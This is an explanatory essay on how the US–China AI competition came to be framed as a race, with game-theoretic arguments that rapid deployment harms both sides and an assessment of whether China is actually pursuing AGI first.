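# The US–China AI Race Framing and the Argument That Rapid Deployment Harms All Parties

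## How AI came to be described as a race between the United States and China

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). Since about 2017, politicians, defence officials and company executives, most of them American, have described the two countries as being in a race that one of them will win by being first. This framing matters for policy because a government that believes it is in a race has a reason to put off any safety rule that might slow it down. Critics argue that every country, including the winner, is harmed when AI is used hurriedly and under few rules.

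### Models, AGI and superintelligence

A modern AI model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from training. Developers run very large amounts of data through it on specialised chips, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. Researchers have no agreed test for either, so competitors racing to build them may disagree about whether anyone has succeeded.

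When American officials in late 2026 speak of leading in "superintelligence," they usually mean leading in AI. In September 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "superintelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" in communications without legal force. The order does not mean that machines have reached superintelligence, as *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược*, from Vietnam's state broadcaster VOV, cautions. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, China's president, Xi Jinping, also agreed to the new term. But Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which still had Xi referring to "AI" in November.

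Developing an AI model means doing the research and training, while deploying it means putting the finished model to use, whether by selling access to the public or by building it into an army's planning software. A company can develop a model without deploying it. This distinction is central to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which analyzes how American restraint would affect Chinese developers. It distinguishes limits on a company's computing power, which slow the growth of capabilities, from longer waits for safety tests before release, which do not. Much of the criticism of racing concerns rapid deployment, meaning the release or use of AI systems before the testing and safeguards that developers would have applied without competitive pressure.

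### From China's 2017 plan to "Winning the Race"

American fear of losing dates from 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence circles noticed at once. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ranked the new contest equal to or above the space race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites this article in its history of the claim, which treats the race as overstated and the companies promoting it as self-interested. The early version of the race included other countries. By September 2018, an article in Foreign Policy, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, excerpted on its site (CNAS 2018), called Beijing and Washington "the current leaders in this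 race" but listed Canada, France and Singapore among the countries that might still make great strides.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was underprepared. "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans," the commissioners wrote. They asked for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money, closer ties between the military and commercial AI firms, and tighter export controls on the machines that make semiconductors.

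The Biden administration took up the idea of export controls in October 2022, imposing sweeping limits on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment used to make them. The reasoning is roughly that training a frontier model takes many advanced chips and American firms design the best ones, so Washington can limit the hardware Chinese engineers need to test their ideas, even if it cannot control the ideas. Jason Matheny, one of the officials WIRED credited with the controls, had earlier worked at the commission, according to Transformer.

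OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the controls, and AGI became the new goal of the race. Senior officials grew concerned about AGI, and three ideas became popular in Washington: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to secure lasting dominance over all rivals. The third idea depends heavily on the second. If AGI arrives gradually, a rival six months behind will have much the same technology six months later, so coming first is worth much less. Still, the three ideas were firmly established by the end of Biden's term. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025, after background conversations with his senior officials, that their every move "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch."

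The race framing reached Congress in its plainest form in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Congress created the commission to advise it, and the Manhattan Project was the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer recounts, Sam Altman of OpenAI had already warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch.

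The Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek published the model's trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware could run it. Within days Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling the release AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) opens its case against the race framing with that speech. In response to R1, David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI policy, said that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same."

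R1 did not clearly support his position. DeepSeek had trained a powerful model with a fraction of its American rivals' computing power, so one could equally have concluded that an American lead takes a lot of resources to gain and can disappear quickly, and that a country should be careful about what it gives up to get one. That interpretation had little influence on policy.

The claim became the headline of national strategy on 23 July 2025, when the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) with the words "Winning the Race" above its title. In the epigraph, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". As quoted by Asia Times, the plan's main text opens by saying that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It then says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the standards for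 everyone else and gain "broad economic and military benefits", and that America must win this race as it won the space race. (The government's website, *AI Action Plan*, describes the benefits as "economic and security" ones.) The plan lists more than 90 federal policy actions under the headings of innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

Those sentences describe the goal as global dominance, which only one country can have, so they rule out two winners before any evidence is considered. They also define the winner as the country whose chips, models and standards everyone else uses, rather than the first country to reach AGI. The space race is a poor comparison for this goal because a Moon landing is a clear endpoint and competition over adoption has none. Sacks said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." His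 colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. The Biden and Trump administrations therefore both said that America was in a race with China, but they defined the race differently.

### Where things stood in late November 2026

In 2026 the two governments began to discuss the dangers of AI while continuing to compete. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. In September they agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the agenda would include exchanging ways to test advanced models before release and to keep human judgement in command. In the same speech, he warned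 against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again, this time targeting data centres outside China where Chinese companies had been renting time on chips they could not import. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access accounts for nearly a quarter of China's supply of AI computing power and smuggled chips for another fifth (*America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, Hindustan Times). Chinese developers had for some time been only about six months behind the Americans, and the new rules may widen that gap.

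In Shenzhen, Trump told leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also asked for care with its "bad elements". Xi had taken a different position in July, telling a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (The Daily Jagran, 2026) covers both statements. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said on television that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. He added that American laboratories needed to maintain their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

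The military agreement is thin so far and rests largely on Bessent's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the governments did not put it in a written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

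### The critics and the questions in dispute

Within months of China's plan, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of race talk from the risks of an actual race. They thought the talk reflected real shifts in strategy by companies and states, but worried that both the talk and the competition could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They looked for other ways to describe the work that would encourage collaboration. A Foreign Affairs essay that CNAS (2019) summarised went further, arguing that the main danger is the perception of a race, because countries that believe they are in one will rush to deploy unsafe systems and endanger themselves as much as their opponents. The fullest statement of the critique is *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). Gilad Abiri, a law professor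 at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, sets aside whether "race" is a good metaphor and examines the argument that safety rules should wait until the race is won, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He asks whether this approach delivers the national security its supporters promise, and thinks it fails on each of its three premises. He also finds a "comparable, though not identical" dynamic in Beijing, quoting Xi in 2018 ordering China to take "the high ground" in core AI technologies.

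The dispute involves three questions: whether the United States and China are both racing towards the same thing, whether speed serves the country that chooses it, and what happens when people describe AI as a race, accurately or not. Answering one does not settle the others. The race could be real and hurrying could still be a mistake, which is close to Abiri's view. Or there could be no race to AGI at present, but enough talk of one could start it. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since come to call the race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly for that reason. Supporters of speed have more to establish than their opponents. They must show that China is a serious competitor for the same prize, that a lead would last long enough to be useful, and that haste would do less harm than the lead is worth.

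## Competition, race, arms race and zero-sum contest

People who write about AI in the United States and China use "competition", "race" and "arms race" almost interchangeably, and often assume that the contest is zero-sum. But each term implies a different claim, and evidence for one claim may not support another.

### What each word claims

A competition needs only rivals who want something they cannot all have in full. Two bakeries on the same street compete year after year with no finish line. A race has one, and what the rivals get depends on who reaches it first. Two laboratories trying to patent the same drug are in a race, because once one has the patent, working faster is of little use to the other.

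In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) deny that AI competition has a finish line. Part of their case is that knowledge leaks quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods. But the release showed rivals that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. In a race, one competitor's progress does not usually help the others advance. Arbel and Tokson do allow for one possible finish line, an AI system good enough to improve itself, whose owner's lead might then keep compounding. Even then, they expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity to let rivals catch up. If that forecast is wrong, "race" may be the right word.

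With no finish line to measure progress against, governments often use rankings. Chatham House reports that many states have made rising in the AI indexes a policy goal, although the indexes are odd targets. The Oxford Insights index gives ten indicators equal weight, so having an AI strategy counts as much as the national rate of internet use.

In an arms race, each side builds up its military in response to the other. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The growth must come from the rivalry rather than from domestic causes, and the rivals must have roughly comparable capabilities. Wallace put normal growth in defence spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25. By this definition,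 a state that modernises its army at an ordinary pace is not in an arms race, even if it has a particular enemy in mind.

In a zero-sum contest, whatever one side gains, the other loses. Poker among friends is zero-sum, since every dollar won is a dollar somebody else lost, but it is not a race. A race need not be zero-sum either. When two countries race to develop a vaccine, both can benefit whichever finishes first. "Zero-sum" also describes arms races poorly. As Scharre points out, both sides can spend vast sums and finish with the same military balance as before, each poorer than if neither had started.

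### Why a shared catastrophe rules out a zero-sum contest

Game theorists give each side a number, its payoff, for every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. Let A(x) be country A's payoff in outcome x, and B(x) country B's. The contest is zero-sum if A(x) + B(x) = 0 for every x. (Any other fixed total would do as well, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.)

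The two countries can therefore never agree which of two outcomes is better. If A(x) is greater than A(y), then B(x) must be smaller than B(y), because B's payoffs are A's with the sign reversed.

Let A(x) and B(x) be the two countries' payoffs from outcome x. Suppose c is a catastrophe that ruins both countries, and s is an outcome both would prefer to it, such as a stalemate. Then A(s) > A(c) and B(s) > B(c), so A(s) + B(s) > A(c) + B(c). The total payoff is not the same in every outcome, so the contest is not zero-sum. Measuring payoffs on another scale does not change this, because rescaling preserves each country's order of preference, and both prefer s to c.

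Some invented payoffs make this easier to see:

| Outcome | Country A | Country B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| B wins | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Shared catastrophe | −100 | −100 | −200 |

The first two rows on their own are a zero-sum contest, which may be why that description feels right to people who think only about who wins. If the countries are evenly matched and nothing can go wrong, each can expect 0 on average. If hurrying brings a one in ten chance of catastrophe, each can expect −10, the same as if it were certain to lose. Both would gain from reducing that risk.

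This argument shows only that the two countries have something to bargain about, which players in a two-sided zero-sum game never do. It does not show that restraint is wise. As in a prisoner's dilemma, a country may still do better by hurrying no matter what its rival does, even though both would prefer that neither hurried. Abiri's thesis requires at least that the contest not be zero-sum, since no policy can leave every nation worse off in a zero-sum contest.

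If AI can make both countries richer or healthier, their combined payoff is not fixed, even if catastrophe is too unlikely to matter. A sceptic who calls the contest zero-sum would therefore have to dismiss the shared benefits as well as the risk of catastrophe.

### Caring about rank

A state can want to stay ahead of its rival even when both stand to gain. Realists, who stress power and self-help in international relations, have long given this as a reason why states turn down deals that would benefit them. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that liberal theorists misunderstood how the absence of a world government discourages cooperation. An Open University course quotes his later remark that states are "acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities". It also quotes Kenneth Waltz, who thought that even large gains for both sides would not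 bring cooperation "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities".

States can care about relative gains to different degrees. Suppose a deal gives country A a benefit of *a* and its rival a benefit of *b*, and A puts a weight *r*, between 0 and 1, on the gap between them. Then A values the deal at (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*(*a* − *b*), which simplifies to *a* − *rb*. At *r* = 0, the rival's benefit makes no difference to A. At *r* = 1, only the gap matters. Two states can turn any contest into a zero-sum one only if *r* = 1 for both, because their valuations are then *a* − *b* and *b* − *a*, which always add up to zero.

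Such states would regard the shared catastrophe in the table as a draw. Even a country with a somewhat weaker obsession would prefer mutual ruin to defeat under those payoffs, once *r* passes about 0.82. A government that expected defeat to mean subjugation might seem to have this preference even if it didn't mind second place for its own sake. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President JD Vance's worry that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", which was a worry about what China would do with a lead.

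Powell (1991) draws a similar distinction in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*. He built a simple game in which states care about relative gains because of the constraints they face rather than because of their preferences. The important constraint is how much a state would lose by using force. If the stronger side can attack with few losses, a gap between the two may later lead to the weaker side's defeat, so the weaker side is right to refuse a deal that widens it. If war would be ruinous for both, the gap is less dangerous and more deals become possible.

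In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon argues that AGI would not free the United States or China, both nuclear powers, from the threat of annihilation by the other. If he is right, Powell's model implies that the two countries have more room to make deals than Waltz's remark suggests, though leaders who wrongly believed that AGI would disarm them would act as if they did not have that room.

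Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern with relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but that its effect weakens as more competitors join. Suppose a deal gives the United States 5 and China 6. In a world of two countries, the United States has fallen behind by 1. If there are ten other countries outside the deal, the United States still falls behind China by 1 but gains 5 on each of the others. The race framing includes only the United States and China, which is the case where concern with relative gains impedes cooperation most. This two-country picture is fairly accurate for frontier models but much less accurate for trade in AI products, where other countries are the customers and some are also competitors.

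In Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it. He thought Powell's model more constructive but said that it left out other reasons for states to be sensitive to relative gains. The three disagree mostly about how often concern for relative gains prevents cooperation, and none of their arguments requires the contest to be zero-sum.

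### Five hard cases

Suppose an American company sells a billion dollars' worth of chips to a Chinese one. Both expect to gain, or there would be no sale, so the transaction is not zero-sum. Whether the American government should object depends on who gains more power from it, and that depends on what the buyer does with the chips. The same hardware can be used to recommend shoes to shoppers or to plan cyberattacks. This is almost exactly Waltz's worry about relative gains, and it is reasonable, but the case for objecting may change with the kind of chip, the number sold and the customer.

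A medical discovery can benefit both countries. If a Chinese laboratory uses AI to find a cancer drug, Chinese companies earn money and prestige, and American patients live longer. Someone who counts the drug as an American defeat must either care a great deal about which country is ahead or expect the same skill in biology to soon be useful for something harmful. Scharre suspects that AI's most consequential long-term advantages will come from civilian uses, such as better healthcare and higher productivity, rather than from weapons.

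Market share for a national "technology stack", the chips, models and software on which other products run, is zero-sum because one country's share can rise only if another's falls. The essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) uses the disputed border between India and China to argue that when two states divide a fixed good, their gains are relative whatever theory they hold. But if the market grows, a country's revenue can rise while its share falls. A country with 60 percent of a $100 billion market earns $60 billion, and if it later has 40 percent of a $300 billion market, it earns $120 billion. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* recommends both revenue and market share as measures of success, but in a case like this the two conflict. A government that wants to set technical standards will probably care more about share, and one that wants prosperity will care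 more about revenue.

A decisive strategic advantage comes closest to the zero-sum picture, because two countries cannot both dominate each other. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lasting victory would require the winner to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted for good. They regard any of these as far from the natural meaning of "winning the race". A rival that saw such a victory coming might attack first, possibly with nuclear weapons. That would be worse for both countries than a stalemate, so even this contest is not zero-sum when all its possible outcomes are counted.

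An AI accident that crosses borders leaves both sides worse off. High-frequency trading systems have contributed to sudden crashes within a single financial system, where Scharre notes that regulators can temporarily halt all trading. Nobody has that authority over states. If automated trading in New York set off a crash that spread to Shanghai, both countries would lose money, though perhaps not equally. A government that cared only about its rank would welcome the crash if its rival lost more, but most governments would presumably prefer to have prevented it.

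### The objections to "arms race" and a reply

Scholars who reject the term do so for different reasons. Later critics cite Asaro's *What is an 'Artificial Intelligence Arms Race' Anyway?* (2019) for the complaint that the term oversimplifies the world by reducing it to states that want only security in a system of pure competition. Scharre's objection is narrower and easier to check. He writes that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that military spending on it is too small to count as an arms race. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Wallace's test concerns the growth of military budgets, which AI's share of spending does not directly measure. Still, even if that $5 billion had doubled in a year, it would have added only 0.7 percentage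 points to the growth of the whole budget.

The spending test may understate AI's military importance, because software is cheap to copy and could change what an army can do without adding much to its budget. Scharre admits that AI spending is hard to count, but he has kept to his view. In a later interview, summarised by Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1 percent of the American defence budget and described an "adoption competition" over which military organisation can learn to use the technology well.

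Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, examine whether "arms race" fits the way governments describe their AI policies. The essay condenses "Arms Race or Innovation Race?", a longer article for which they analysed 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. If AI policy were an arms race, the papers should describe AI as a weapon, security as the goal and a rival's gain as a loss. Some passages fit this description, such as a mention of "killer bees" in one Chinese document. But the papers more often present AI as a key technology for the whole economy, mix security with prosperity and status, and alternate between zero-sum thinking and the hope that everyone can gain. The US papers stress leadership and relative advantage more than the EU papers do. Schmid and colleagues instead propose the term "geopolitical innovation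 race", meaning a competition for technological supremacy among networks of states, companies and universities that also cooperate.

The article may be too optimistic about cooperation. PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025), a notice from the research group behind it, concedes that states rarely use their opportunities to cooperate. The strategy papers that the article cites also date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT and well before "Winning the Race" became the title of an American national plan. Such papers show how governments want to describe themselves, which is not always how they behave.

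The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) asks why the arms race metaphor persists when AI clearly has wide economic uses. One answer is that technologies with wide economic uses have shifted military power before, so a government that ignored steam engines because they were not weapons would have made a terrible mistake. Scharre gives the history. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany. In Russia, which industrialised late, it grew by 7 percent, so the country fell far behind despite its absolute gain. In 1790 China made about a third of the world's manufactured goods and Europe about a quarter; by 1900 Europe made 62 percent and China 6 percent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land.

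Scharre therefore accepts that countries may be in a "technology race" to adopt AI across their industries. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* uses more military language, though it too rejects the idea of a single AI arms race. It describes AI as intensifying several overlapping competitions, including those in nuclear deterrence, cyberwarfare and air warfare.

The reply refutes the view that a civilian technology has no military importance. But the industrial gap opened over decades and depended on how widely countries used the new machines, so it is weak evidence about the value of releasing a given model six months before a rival does. Scharre also does not think that dropping the word "arms" makes the competition safe. In a security dilemma, two militaries can each automate more of their decisions to keep up with the other, and both can end up with less control over a war even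 if neither spends an unusual amount.

### Which finish line, and what it means for chips

People who agree that there is a race still disagree about what would count as winning it. Kreps and colleagues asked for papers on the race to AGI without defining "race", and the papers in their collection do not share a definition. They also mention an article in which Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five races between the United States and China alone. The two goals that matter most in American policy are reaching AGI first and having the world run on American technology. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) describes Washington as extending its influence over every layer of AI technology in the name of winning, which could serve either goal.

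The difference matters in practice when a Chinese cloud company tries to order 100,000 advanced American chips. If winning means reaching AGI first, the United States should refuse the order. Each chip sold would help China reach AGI and, if chips are scarce, leave one fewer for American laboratories. The lost revenue would hardly matter if reaching AGI first secured lasting dominance.

If winning means that the world runs on American technology, filling a Chinese order for American chips is a small victory. Chinese developers will write their software for those chips, the seller will have more money to design the next generation, and Chinese chipmakers will lose a customer. Refusing the order would give those chipmakers a protected home market, in which they could improve until they were ready to compete abroad. People who want to beat China can therefore disagree about whether to fill the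 same order, depending on what they mean by winning.

The possible compromises do not remove the conflict. Washington could sell China older chips, but this works for the AGI racer only if large numbers of them cannot substitute for newer ones. Or it could sell to everyone except China and try to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips abroad, as it did in November 2026. That makes good sense as a way to slow Chinese developers, but it works against adoption because American hardware loses some of its users. An official who wants both could argue that the world will build on American technology only while American models are the best. Adoption would then depend on keeping that lead, and the official would need to show that customers choose technology based on which models are best. Arbel and Tokson point out that users also care about price, speed and reliability.

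They also doubt that denying chips is as effective as it once was. In their account, the American lead rested largely on computing power before o1, but the contest then shifted towards better algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate with the hardware they had. That weakens the case for refusing the order, though probably not by much, since Chinese developers would hardly rent and smuggle American chips if they could manage without them.

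## Whether China is running the same race

The claim that China is racing the United States can mean three things. China may be competing in AI, seeking strong companies, wide use of the technology and independence from American suppliers. It may be trying to reach AGI or superintelligence before anyone else. Or it may not be trying yet, but would start if it believed the United States was racing. Almost nobody disputes that China is competing. The case for hurrying usually assumes that China wants to reach AGI first. That case is weaker if China would race only in response, because American haste could then prompt it to start.

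### What would count as evidence

The useful evidence about China is anything a government would do only if it were racing to AGI. Buying chips, subsidising start-ups and making speeches about leading the world don't meet that test, because a government that only wanted more productive factories would do the same.

| Kind of evidence | Expected in a state-led race to AGI | Expected of any ambitious competitor |
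|---|---|---|
| Declared aims | A national target of reaching AGI first | Calls to lead the world in AI |
| Spending | Huge sums for a few very large training efforts | Large sums spread over many firms and uses |
| Computing power | The state gathers scarce chips into one project | Officials help many firms to get chips |
| Secrecy | Leading laboratories stop publishing their models | Companies keep some trade secrets |
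| Military programmes | The army funds or controls the main AGI effort | The army uses AI in weapons and planning |

These tests can detect only a state-run race, and the United States would not clearly pass them either, because its best models belong to private companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also points out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government set on reaching superintelligence first would hardly do that. Chinese companies might likewise race to AGI without orders from Beijing, so their aims need separate attention.

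### The case that the story is American

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which appeared as a book chapter in 2026, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, argues against the strong form of the race story, in which AI speeds up AI research until the leader's advantage becomes permanent. He thinks AI could plausibly reach that point, but denies that China is trying to get there first. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). He finds the strong story almost exclusively in the West, and says that the race to AGI that does exist is between mostly American companies. He concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated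 actors".

He adds that many of the people who tell the story stand to gain from it, through investment or lighter regulation. That is a good reason to check what they say, but they may still be right. Even if Americans invented the story, only evidence from China can show that it is false.

In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and saw current methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. The country's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. Their long-term aim was development, especially an economy that depended less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also saw no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project. Their report is better evidence about China's intentions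 than the motives of American lobbyists are, but it describes what advisers believed in 2025, and beliefs about how near AGI is can change quickly.

### What the Chinese plans ask for

The AI+ initiative is China's programme for using AI throughout its economy. Transformer calls it the most comprehensive blueprint for the country's AI strategy and finds no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. Like the 2015 Internet+ programme, it aims to spread a technology across industries, and its most urgent purposes are to boost growth and cope with demographic change. According to a Newsweek report summarised in Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), the goal is to have AI throughout society by 2035. The intended uses are fairly practical. Robots would replace retiring workers, and patients in poor rural areas would consult digital versions of specialists from the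 big cities.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes this as a sign that the government has not committed to a particular approach. That seems right, since governments don't usually plan to explore several paths after choosing one. But the phrase also shows that AGI has a small place in Chinese planning.

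An earlier Politburo statement sounds more ambitious. In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Communist Party's top policymaking body stressed the "development of artificial general intelligence" and the need for an innovation ecosystem around it. This is the believer's strongest evidence in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an imagined argument between a believer in a Chinese AGI race and a sceptic. The statement is hard to interpret partly because the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence". A leader using it in early 2023 could have meant a machine that matches people at most cognitive tasks, or just a program like ChatGPT that does many jobs instead of only recognising faces. The English translation makes the first meaning look certain.

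Other Chinese statements describe AI as a technology to adopt widely. The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning body, has compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. These comparisons suggest a long process of adoption, but the outcome still matters to Xi, who has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). Xi opened the World AI Conference in July 2026, and Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, saw his presence as part of a push to raise AI from a technological priority to a pillar of geopolitical strategy. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes a fight for "AI supremacy" that China is waging through state control and domestic adoption. These sources provide strong evidence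 that China competes in AI, but very little of that evidence concerns reaching AGI first.

### Money and computing power

Economists estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, which averages less than $8 billion a year. Private funding for AI in the United States came to $285 billion in 2025. Both totals come from a New York Times report that enikos.gr's *Το σχέδιο του για να κατακτήσει το μέλλον της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* summarises.

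The comparison favours the sceptics, however, because it sets two decades, for most of which AI was a minor industry, against the middle of a boom, and leaves out private money in China. In 2025 the Chinese government and state banks promised hundreds of billions of dollars more. Amadori and colleagues cite one of these promises, 1 trillion yuan for AI and robotics, as a sign that Beijing was becoming more interested. The promised money has yet to be spent, and funding robots in car factories supports AGI indirectly at best, but the gap in total funding is probably narrower than the long-run figure implies.

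The gap looks wider for companies that say they want AGI. When Transformer compared Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, with OpenAI, Zhipu had raised around $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. ChinaTalk's sceptic cites an earlier government "AI megaproject" that cost only $300 million and ended up funding dozens of small research projects.

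China's low spending on AI does not prove that it lacks the ambition to race, because a country that wanted to race but lacked the means would behave in much the same way. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, largely because of American export controls, and its developers have less capital. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale in those conditions. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the Chinese focus on efficiency, adoption and robotics both to these constraints and to government policy.

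China's use of the chips it has is more revealing. A government that wants AGI quickly has a stronger reason to pool its computing power when chips are scarce, because a single frontier project needs so much of it. Yet Transformer reports no concerted move to centralise computing power, a step it considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI. Instead, the authorities have been helping firms of all sizes get it. At a technology park outside Beijing, the city government gives companies computing power worth tens of millions of dollars. Export controls can explain China's chip shortage but not its decision to spread computing power across many firms.

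That policy could change. When Xi visited the park in February 2026, he told entrepreneurs, researchers and officials that China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. The Institute for Progress estimates that much of China's computing power is rented abroad or comes from smuggled chips, so outsiders might be slow to notice a change.

### Chinese companies and scientists who want AGI

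The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's has called it the company's primary objective. These declared aims are similar to those of American companies, so at least some companies in China are trying to reach AGI.

How much a company's aim tells us about its country depends on how free the company is to pursue it. *The AGI race between the US and China doesn't exist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the temporary disappearance in 2020 of Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, as a warning to Chinese executives not to challenge the Party. But if Beijing can silence a famous billionaire, it has presumably decided to tolerate a company that announces AGI as its main goal, although that is far from making AGI a national project.

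CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, disagrees most directly with Ó hÉigeartaigh over state policy. It agrees that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society, but says that China has "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". It says China is funding several routes at once: Western-style large models, AI modelled on the brain, systems that link brains to computers, and embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Several prominent Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely route to an early form of AGI.

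Transformer draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar facts. It cites Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, who both think that true AGI must be embodied. Transformer concludes from this variety of opinion that the Chinese are not pursuing the same goal as Silicon Valley, while CSET concludes that they are pursuing it in several ways. CSET's interpretation is more convincing on this point. If machines must learn from the physical world to become generally intelligent, then a programme to fill factories with robots is partly AGI research, and a focus on adoption is no longer evidence against an interest in AGI.

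Still, the CSET article gives clearer evidence that China wants AGI than that it is in a hurry. Funding several routes is compatible with urgency, as the original Manhattan Project developed uranium and plutonium bombs in parallel. But the article gives no funding amounts or deadlines, and without them one can't tell a race from a broad research programme.

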